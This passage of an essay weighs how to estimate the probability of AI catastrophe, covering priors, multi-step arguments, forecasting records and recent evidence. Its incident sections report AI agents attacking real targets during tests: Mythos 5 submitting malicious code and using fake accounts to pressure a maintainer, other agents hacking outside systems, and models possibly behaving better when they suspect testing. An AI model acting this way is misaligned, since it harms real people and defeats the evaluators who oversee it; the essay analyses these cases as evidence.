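| Species that met a much more intelligent one | 1 of 1 | 67% | +1.0 bit |

The first and last rows are 7.6 bits apart, which is more than three quarters of the distance between 1% and 90%. But the last two rows are based on almost no data. Laplace's rule gives 50% when there are no cases, so the 33% and the 67% come mostly from the formula.

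Each class also has its own faults. If a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so a record kept by survivors would look reassuring in any case. Robins mentioned this problem in 2025 and gave it more weight in 2026. It doesn't explain every failed prediction, though, because people would have survived to record a worldwide famine or a global dictatorship.

Carlsmith considers the chimpanzee argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Intelligence may not be the right explanation for human power, since a single uneducated human without tools would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Most importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people choose how to build and train AI systems. The analogy therefore can't settle the disagreement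 between the two sides, which is about whether people can steer AI well enough.

The history of technology supports either starting point. An optimist can say that important inventions usually do what their makers intended. A pessimist can reply that the makers seldom foresaw the long-term effects, and that social media companies, for example, did little to prepare for how their products might change society.

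Carlsmith and Nate Soares disagree about how governments would respond to a warning about AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and bets that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He expects them to waste any warning about AI too. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that changed nuclear policy. They agree about what happened in each case, so their disagreement is about which one AI will resemble.

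### Designed machines or emergent behaviour?

People may choose different comparisons because they have different ideas of what an AI system is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such ideas in the transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and premises, and a third combined their results. The models labelled each premise as a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

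On existential risk, the researchers found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and the models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. For each of these, the models looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two columns below would match.

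| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

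Koçak and colleagues summarise the whole debate as design against emergence. The design view treats an AI system as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, while the emergence view treats it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what anyone can foresee. Field found a similar division by questionnaire, between "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent". Because the two studies used such different methods, their agreement is some reason to think the division is real.

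The label fits the pessimists better than the optimists. The pessimists' most common argument, which appeared in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers, was that a superintelligent system would pursue goals that leave no room for humans. The optimists' most common argument was that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Only six of their chains relied on the idea that AI would lack dangerous drives because it is designed, not evolved. The models grouped the arguments on each side, but the researchers matched the two sides by hand, so the contrast is partly their interpretation.

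The finding about forecasts is also less informative than it looks, because a disagreement over whether AI will escape control is close to the disagreement we wanted to explain. The interviews span eight years, so a guest from 2018 and a guest from 2026 may make different forecasts only because the earlier guest had seen much less AI progress. In 76% of cases, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196, which suggests that the extraction was reliable but doesn't show whether the guests' public reasoning is what convinced them.

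### Counting the steps to catastrophe

A person with a settled view of AI still has to turn it into a number. Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, split one argument for AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the chance that all of them are true. Soares later gave quick estimates for the same premises.

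| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 85% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5 and 6. They permanently disempower nearly everyone, and this is an existential catastrophe | about 37% | 95% |
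| All six | about 5% | 69% |

The first four of Carlsmith's figures multiply to 13.5%, so the last two must multiply to 37% for the total to be about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%, an increase of at least 1.1 bits.

Soares objects that this method produces low answers almost automatically. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near the middle. If every step gets 50%, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Adding steps lowers the answer even if nobody has learned anything, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

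He recommends also listing what humanity needs in order to survive. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes safety seriously. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Teshi described the same contrast in the 2023 collaboration. With six steps at 50% each, the two methods give answers 12 bits apart. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* contains the related complaint that Carlsmith asks how we might avoid a catastrophe instead of how we might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

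In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) gives a much longer list of conditions for survival. Among other things, researchers must spot every lethal problem in time, a leading company must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody may leak the technology. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%. A commenter pointed out that the list leaves out one of its main assumptions, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

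Multiplying the probabilities in a long list can also make the outcome look too unlikely, whether the outcome is survival or catastrophe, because the items may depend on the same thing. Suppose survival requires four things to go right, and each has an even chance when considered alone. Multiplying gives 6%. But suppose all four depend on whether governments and companies are competent, which is also an even chance. If they are, each thing has a 90% chance of going right, and if they aren't, 10%. Each still has an even chance overall, but the chance that all four go right is 33%. Once the first has gone right, governments and companies are probably competent, so the second has an 82% chance and, if that goes right too, the third has an 89% chance.

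Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated in this way, and that the true chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their probabilities. He remains pessimistic because he thinks we are probably in the incompetent world. The same correction would raise Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if he treated the steps leading to it as more independent than they are. Carlsmith had warned of this risk in his report, and told Soares he was considering raising his probability for premise 5 because of it.

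Carlsmith's main answer is that some claims really do have many parts. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities of the parts. He thinks AI catastrophe has at least three separate parts: advanced AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be difficult, and people have to fail at it. He also doubts that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might solve an easy problem in under 20 years.

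I think Carlsmith is right that the number of steps explains little of his disagreement with Soares. When Soares used three premises instead of six, his answer rose from 69% to 77%, or about 0.6 bits. On the same six premises, the two men are 5.4 bits apart. They disagree most about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether AI systems that seek power would go on to take all of it. How the argument is divided into steps matters most for people who have no firm opinion about each step and choose a probability near the middle.

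### How one estimate rose from 2.76% to 17.42%

Robins's published working shows how much the layout can matter. In June 2025 he assigned probabilities to podcast host Liron Shapira's list of claims that contradict the case for catastrophe. For instance, he gave a 15% chance that artificial general intelligence would not arrive by 2040 and a 20% chance that people would be able to stop a misaligned system. Combining his probabilities gave a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040.

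He then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments were behaving as though the risk was small. The combined factor of 0.09 reduced the figure from 30.63% to 2.76%.

Robins called these Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios, but he multiplied the probability by them when he should have multiplied the odds. Multiplying the odds gives 3.8%. As one reader noticed, his mistake also meant the method could never give more than 9%, even for someone who started out certain of doom.

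A year later, his estimate was 42.22% before the reductions and 17.42% after them. He now gave the 2025 figures as 37.5% and 3.38%. Some news had worried him, such as AI systems hacking into databases while admitting that it was wrong. But he was reassured that companies and governments had reacted to early incidents, so he put the chance that people could stop a misaligned system at 30%, up from 20%.

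The larger change was in what he did next. He dropped the factors for failed predictions and for the behaviour of insiders. In place of the factor for superforecasters, he took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median and 40% on his own figure:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The 2025 method would have turned 42.22% into 3.8%. So Robins's changed views about AI raised the estimate from 3.38% to 3.8%, and the new method raised it to 17.42%. His changed views account for about 0.2 bits of the 2.6-bit rise. Reversing the order of the two changes gives nearly the same split.

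The starting point also depends on the kind of average used. Robins averaged probabilities, but he notes that he could have adjusted logarithmically. Averaging log-odds with the same weights gives 4.9%, which is 2 bits lower than 17.42%, even though the beliefs about AI and superforecasters are the same. The 0.88% is also the probability of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite the event he was estimating.

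Robins is unusual only in having shown his working, so it would be unfair to single him out. Before the first calculation, he already believed the answer was between 1% and 5%, and when the result fell in the middle of that range, he warned his readers about confirmation bias. Others who quote a single percentage may have made similar choices without noticing.

### One bit for all the arguments

Logan Zoellner takes a simpler approach in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. He describes his prior as very low and takes it from what he considers the consensus, which was 13% on the prediction market Manifold. He ignores the arguments he considers bad, such as long lists of unsupported claims. He thinks the weak ones mostly repeat a single idea, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, so he counts them together as one bit of evidence.

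Scoring the arguments together is sensible, because ten versions of the same argument are not ten pieces of evidence. Zoellner writes that one bit takes him from 13% to 30%, but one bit only doubles the odds, which moves 13% to 23%. Reaching 30% takes about one and a half bits. Adding the bit may also count the arguments twice, since people who bet on AI catastrophe have presumably already heard that AI might be dangerous. Zoellner grants this, and adds the bit only to show how little difference it would make.

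One commenter agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but thought the arguments for survival were no better. No species has ever built something more intelligent than itself, so the commenter started at 50% "for sheer lack of evidence either way". The two starting points are 2.7 bits apart, nearly three times the weight Zoellner gives to all the arguments he takes seriously.

Even a neutral-sounding starting point of 50% depends on how we divide up the possibilities. With two outcomes, doom and survival, equal shares give doom 50%. If we divide doom into extinction and permanent disempowerment, equal shares for the three outcomes give doom 67%. If we instead divide survival into a future with advanced AI and one without it, doom gets 33%. Another approach gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, but people disagree about which hypotheses are simple.

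### Should anyone use these numbers?

The numbers depend so much on choices like these that we might conclude they are worthless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to that conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a well-tested theory or a good forecasting record, and that none of these works for AI catastrophe.

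The starting point for estimating asteroid risk is better justified. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any they have seen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing comparable exists for AI, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

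A forecasting record doesn't help either, because we can't use it to tell who exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. They compare the two using the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of each forecast. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would score better. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If both predicted the same ones, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could make.

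They think governments shouldn't use a probability that reasonable people can reject as grounds for restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise.

Carlsmith had already given one answer to this kind of objection. He asks readers to treat his numbers as tentative, but he prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk" because they make it easier to see where people disagree. He adds that our actions often amount to bets about the future, whether or not we state the odds. A government that leaves open models unrestricted is also betting that the risk is too small to justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an estimate of 10% can't justify a policy by itself, but the same is true of an estimate of 0.1%.

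They also argue that existing estimates are probably too high, because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and because a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they count against the claim that nobody can assess the estimates. Judging that an estimate is probably inflated requires comparing how people arrived at it with a better method.

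### Does the evidence allow more than one rational answer?

Philosophers disagree about whether two people with the same evidence can rationally hold different opinions. The uniqueness thesis is that a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in any claim. If that is true, and A and B have the same evidence, at least one of their starting points, 1% and 30%, is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Permissivists think evidence sometimes allows several rational answers, in which case A and B may both be reasonable.

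The main argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes opinions arbitrary. If A admits that 30% would have been just as rational, it is hard to see why A should keep believing 1% and plan accordingly. Permissivists answer that Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior but not which prior to start with. Attempts to find the one correct prior run into problems like the one with 50%. People may also reasonably differ over how much they value simple explanations, or how willing they are to risk believing something false.

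Permissivism doesn't make every prior acceptable, though. We can still criticise people for giving inconsistent answers, counting the same evidence twice, or using a number that would change if they divided up the possibilities differently. We can make these criticisms without knowing the correct prior, and they apply to several of the estimates above.

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) offers a stronger test, based on how people came to have their priors. He gives the example of someone who strongly believes that fleas sing, then learns that an experimenter caused the belief by tampering with their brain. Keeping the belief would seem irrational. Hanson suggests that the same may be true of someone who is more optimistic than their sister only because they inherited a different gene.

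To make this exact, Hanson imagines each person at an earlier point, before they know which prior they will receive. Their beliefs at that point are a "pre-prior". He requires the two to fit together:

pre-prior probability of an event, given that I receive prior p = probability that p assigns to the event

Suppose a coin toss gave A a prior of 1% and B a prior of 30%, and could just as easily have done the reverse. The coin has nothing to do with AI, so A's pre-prior must give catastrophe the same probability whichever way it lands. But Hanson's condition requires that probability to be 1% if A receives the low prior and 30% if A receives the high one, so A can't satisfy both requirements. To keep the 1%, A has to believe that whatever produced it was connected with how dangerous AI is, and that whatever produced B's 30% had no such connection except through A's own prior.

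Few people in this debate have an obvious reason to think that their own background is a reliable guide to the danger of AI and the other side's isn't. Carlsmith writes that he and his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for concern about AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, which may have taught them to expect little change.

Hanson's argument doesn't establish which number is right. Pre-priors can also differ, and if A and B disagree about where their priors came from, both can satisfy his condition and keep their numbers. One can also reject the condition. *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* quotes an exchange in which a critic supposes that he would have had far less rational beliefs if he had been born in the Dark Ages. The critic says he would have been mistaken then, and that this is no reason to doubt what he believes now. Hanson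 replies that such a person isn't "pre-rational" as he defined it, and that his argument is aimed at people who accept that the others are not crazy. Someone who thinks the other side's upbringing or training has damaged their judgement can therefore escape the argument, but they have to state that view and defend it.

The most natural way to justify a prior is by experience. An engineer might start with a low probability of catastrophe after years of watching companies fix dangerous faults, and a security researcher might start with a high one after years of watching defences fail. Hanson would count this as a difference in information, which doesn't belong in the prior. If the two told each other what they had seen, each could treat it as evidence and work out a likelihood ratio for it.

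## How strongly does the evidence so far favour either side?

The engineer and the security researcher would each have to ask how probable the other's experiences were if catastrophe is coming, compared with if it isn't. The same question applies to public events. People arguing about P(doom) most often cite four kinds: AI has improved quickly, AI systems have misbehaved, no catastrophe has happened yet, and governments and companies have begun to react. For most of these, people have to guess the probabilities afterwards, when hindsight can distort them. Fast progress is the exception, because forecasters recorded their probabilities in 2022.

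### Fast progress

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast how well AI systems would do on three standard tests and when one would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Bits |
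|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| All four, if independent | 0.2% | 0.003% | 65 | 6.0 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. But neither group predicted the results well. If the results were independent, the experts gave the full set a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000.

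The 65 is too high because it was calculated as if the four results were independent. More computing power and better training methods raise scores on all four tests, so anyone who had seen the first three results would have found the fourth much less surprising.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose both groups agreed that each result had an 80% chance in a world of fast progress and a 5% chance in a world of slow progress, and differed only over which world they were in. The average forecast for the four results was 24.6% among experts and 9.7% among superforecasters, which corresponds to a 26% and a 6% chance of the fast world. The chance of all four results is then 10.7% for the experts and 2.6% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 4, or 2 bits instead of 6. In this model, both groups should now be almost certain that they are in the fast world.

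The experts' forecasts for energy technology are a reason not to read too much into their success on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them look better on AI and worse on energy. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that assumed nothing would change.

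All of this evidence concerns the speed of AI progress, which only partly determines the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires advanced AI, then advanced AI arrives in every world where a catastrophe happens, so the likelihood ratio for its arrival is 1 divided by the probability that it arrives in a world without catastrophe. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For that person, learning that such AI will definitely arrive by then would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, or 0.15 bits. Early arrival would be stronger evidence, because it leaves more years before 2100 in which a catastrophe could happen.

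Superforecasters who doubted that AGI would come soon have further to move. In the tournament's follow-up survey, assuming AGI by 2070 raised their median for extinction from 0.225% to 1%, or 2.2 bits. It raised the experts' median from 2% to 6%, or 1.6 bits. By each group's own answers, news about the speed of AI progress should raise its median by roughly that much at most. Someone who mistook the factor of 65 for evidence of extinction and applied it to the superforecasters' 0.38% would get 20%.

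Faster progress could also make advanced AI more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes this view of METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. He notes that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI development, and that METR's assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines. He also expects that progress this fast would go badly and would probably kill everyone. This expectation comes from his view of how hard AI is to control, which METR wasn't measuring. Someone who expects AI to speed up safety research as well could accept the doubling without sharing his expectation.

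Forecasting records so far favour neither side. If the most accurate forecasters had tended to give high estimates of catastrophe, or low ones, that would have been indirect evidence for their view. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Many of the forecasting questions were about energy or weapons, so skill at answering them may have little to do with judging AI.

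### AI systems that misbehave

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well several AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to its model Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs. In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

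The incident can be read as reassuring. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused the code, AISI found no resulting harm, and the test conditions were unlike commercial use. On this reading, AISI's test served its purpose of showing what would happen without the usual protections, and the institute has since tightened its security. AISI (2026) still calls the incident serious.

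The alarming reading draws on AISI researchers' recreation of the test in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The effect was strongest in Mythos 5, but models from other companies produced similar results. If a model sincerely believed that everything was simulated, its attacks would reveal little about how it treats real people. That excuse is much weaker if the model's reasons are invalid, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

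OpenAI's agents have also attacked real targets. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes hundreds of them hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Benton blames competition for pushing every company to spend too little on safety, and he expects much worse incidents to follow. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly by luck. A more hopeful reader would point out that people noticed the attack, METR investigated it, and humanity got a warning without suffering a catastrophe.

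The apparent rate of such behaviour depends heavily on the denominator. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs at AISI, while the other models did so in one of their 79 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems after a misconfiguration connected a test to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts. But that search covered every kind of activity, much of which gave the model no chance to attack anyone. All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

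To turn any of this into a likelihood ratio, we need to know how probable such incidents were if no catastrophe is coming. They may have been quite probable, since new technologies often misfire early on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks like these had a 95% chance of happening by the end of 2026 if catastrophe is coming and a 70% chance if it isn't. The ratio is then about 1.4, or 0.4 bits, and someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 20% would move to 25%. If there had been no such attacks, the ratio would have been 5% to 30%, or 1 to 6, and the same person would have moved to 4%. On these figures, the incidents are weak evidence because nearly everyone expected something of the kind. Someone who thought AI systems were controllable tools, and gave such attacks only a 20% chance if no catastrophe is coming, should treat them as almost 5 to 1 evidence for catastrophe.

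Good behaviour raises the same problem in reverse. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seemed to him pretty well aligned and that he remained very worried about future ones. Someone can consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence if they would expect it whether or not catastrophe is coming. But misbehaviour can then be strong evidence only if they thought it very unlikely. If the chance of good behaviour is 99% when catastrophe is coming and 99.9% when it isn't, good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 and misbehaviour a ratio of 10. A person who expected misbehaviour all along can't treat good behaviour as weak evidence and misbehaviour as strong evidence. Joe Carlsmith, whose 5% estimate appeared earlier, recalls hearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept "empirical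 arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", and comments that evidence does not work like that.

Some improvements in model behaviour are hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better in AISI's test, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware of being tested. Better training would be good news, but greater test awareness would be bad news, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get the same improved scores. Unless testers can tell the two explanations apart, the improvement is weak evidence for either side.

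### Safe because weak

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with "low" as a best guess, but gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They thought the company's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

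METR had reached a similar view of four companies earlier in the year, when it studied "rogue deployments", meaning groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

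Safety that depends on models being too weak to cause a catastrophe is reassuring about 2026 but provides almost no evidence about the risk by 2100. Such models won't cause a catastrophe whether or not their stronger successors will, so the finding that the risk is low because the models are limited has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Had METR found that the risk was low because training had reliably given the models good goals, the ratio would have been well below 1, since that finding is much more probable in a world where the problem is solvable. Some people think all evidence available before the dangerous systems exist has the same weakness.

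The verdict is also weaker evidence if METR would have reached it even if the risk were not low. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with them and had sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. If a reviewer would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it isn't, a report of "low" favours low risk by only about 1.6 to 1. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that the second figure is below 60% for METR, since a reviewer who wanted to please the company would be unlikely to call its report inadequate.

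### No catastrophe yet

The absence of a catastrophe so far can only favour the sceptics. We were certain to reach the end of 2026 safely if no catastrophe is coming by 2100, whereas if one is coming, our chance of getting this far equals the share of the risk that falls after 2026.

Suppose someone put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and thought that 5% of that risk lay before 2027. Spreading the risk evenly from the tournament's close in October 2022 to 2100 would put just over 5% of it before 2027. Surviving to 2027 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which lowers the estimate from 20% to 19.2%. If half of the risk had lain before 2027, the ratio would be 0.5 and the estimate would fall to 11%. Four years without a catastrophe can therefore refute a prediction of early disaster, but they are only weak evidence against a prediction of disaster at some point this century.

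The tournament's AI experts expected even less of the risk to come early. Their median estimates for extinction caused by AI were 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, which puts less than 1% of the risk before 2030. Reaching 2030 safely would lower the 3% only to 2.98%. A decade without catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within that time. Someone who gave catastrophe a 10% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100 would lower the 20% to 11% if none had occurred by 2036.

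It also matters whether the dangerous period has begun. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you plan a long drive at 3 p.m. and there is a 10% chance that the trip falls through. An accident-free morning is no evidence that the drive will be safe. Your probability of having an accident today should rise slightly as 3 p.m. approaches and the trip is still on, then fall during the drive as the remaining distance shrinks. If METR is right that the models of July 2026 posed little risk mainly because they weren't capable enough, AI's record so far comes mostly from before the dangerous period, like the accident-free morning.

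A sceptic can fairly object that this reasoning needs an end date, because if every safe year is taken to mean only that the dangerous systems have not yet arrived, no number of safe years can count against the prediction. Concerned people can avoid this problem by stating in advance which systems they consider dangerous and how much of the risk they expect within the first few years of using them.

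### How governments and companies have reacted

In the 2023 collaboration, one concerned participant lowered their probability of catastrophe from 60% to 30%, citing the political response to GPT-4. That changed their odds from 3:2 to 3:7. If the political response was the whole reason, they treated it as 3.5 to 1 evidence against catastrophe, or 1.8 bits. Carlsmith also noticed that in the months after GPT-4's release, some pessimists found more sympathy for worries about AI than they had expected, which made them slightly more hopeful.

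A ratio of 3.5 to 1 would be right if, for example, a response like that had a 70% chance of happening in a world that avoids catastrophe and a 20% chance in a world that doesn't. The 20% looks low, because many politicians would also be frightened in a world heading for catastrophe. Greater danger tends to provoke a stronger response, so a response is good news only to the extent that it is stronger than one would have expected for that level of danger.

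Companies' behaviour is just as open to interpretation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports an October 2026 exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed nine reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the removal from its safety policy of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with safety measures that had cost the company money. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, when regulation was unpopular, put strict biological safeguards on its models, and delayed the release of Mythos.

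Amodei called the first four items on Calvin's list, including the computing deals, ordinary business. If so, they provide almost no evidence, since an AI company would do the same whether or not it was going to behave responsibly in a crisis. Choices that require sacrifice are stronger evidence because a careless company would be less likely to make them. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases, which brings the likelihood ratio back towards 1.

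Calvin's list also includes a case in which a company changed its reading of the evidence. Anthropic had written to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents in which Claude attacked outsiders better than misaligned goals did, but it later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there.

Even if everyone agreed that Anthropic was sincere, they would disagree about how much its sincerity should lower the probability of catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks the company looks good if making AI safe is hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder. Suppose careful companies would prevent a catastrophe in the first case but could not in the second. News that a company is careful should then lower the estimate of someone who expects the first case and barely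 change the estimate of someone who expects the second. As with deception and misuse earlier, the difference comes from their priors.

Promises are weaker evidence than actions. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for this and that Anthropic could withdraw any powers it has. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its regulator. If evaluators report something that seriously harms the company and still keep their access, that will be much better evidence than the promise.

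### Alarm that people could see coming

Much of what happened between 2022 and 2026 was predictable in outline, and a Bayesian should have allowed for it in advance. Carlsmith wrote about this after noticing that people, himself included, grew more worried each time a better model came out. By the rule that applied to the Harvard newcomers, today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold later. If you expect better models to make you more worried, today's estimate should already include some of that worry.

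His example involves GPT-6, which was then still hypothetical. Suppose you see an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". You would put doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today has to be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone who accepts all three inputs but gives 10% as an overall estimate has made a mistake, and an opponent could profit from it. Carlsmith imagines a person who guesses in advance that a scary GPT-6 would bring them only to 20%. They agree to sell, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. The price is $30, which seems a good deal for a ticket they expect to value at $20. When the model arrives they find themselves at 50%, and have to sell for $30 something they now think is worth $50. (Nobody could collect on such a ticket, but the inconsistency is the same.)

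You can know which way your estimate will probably move without breaking the rule. In another of Grace's examples, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will tell you. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You will probably pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. But there is a 20% chance that you will see a sign and your risk will fall to zero, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 8%. A sceptic who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless is in this position, and can expect to grow somewhat more worried as it approaches.

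Large rises are different, because the chance that your estimate will one day be x times as high can't be more than 1 in x. This is the general form of the limit on the 2023 sceptics' very low estimates. It applies equally to pessimists, whose low estimate is for the chance of survival. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves a 0.01% chance of survival. Coming down to 99% would multiply that chance by 100, so he should see at most a 1% chance of ever holding the 99% that other sources already attribute to him.

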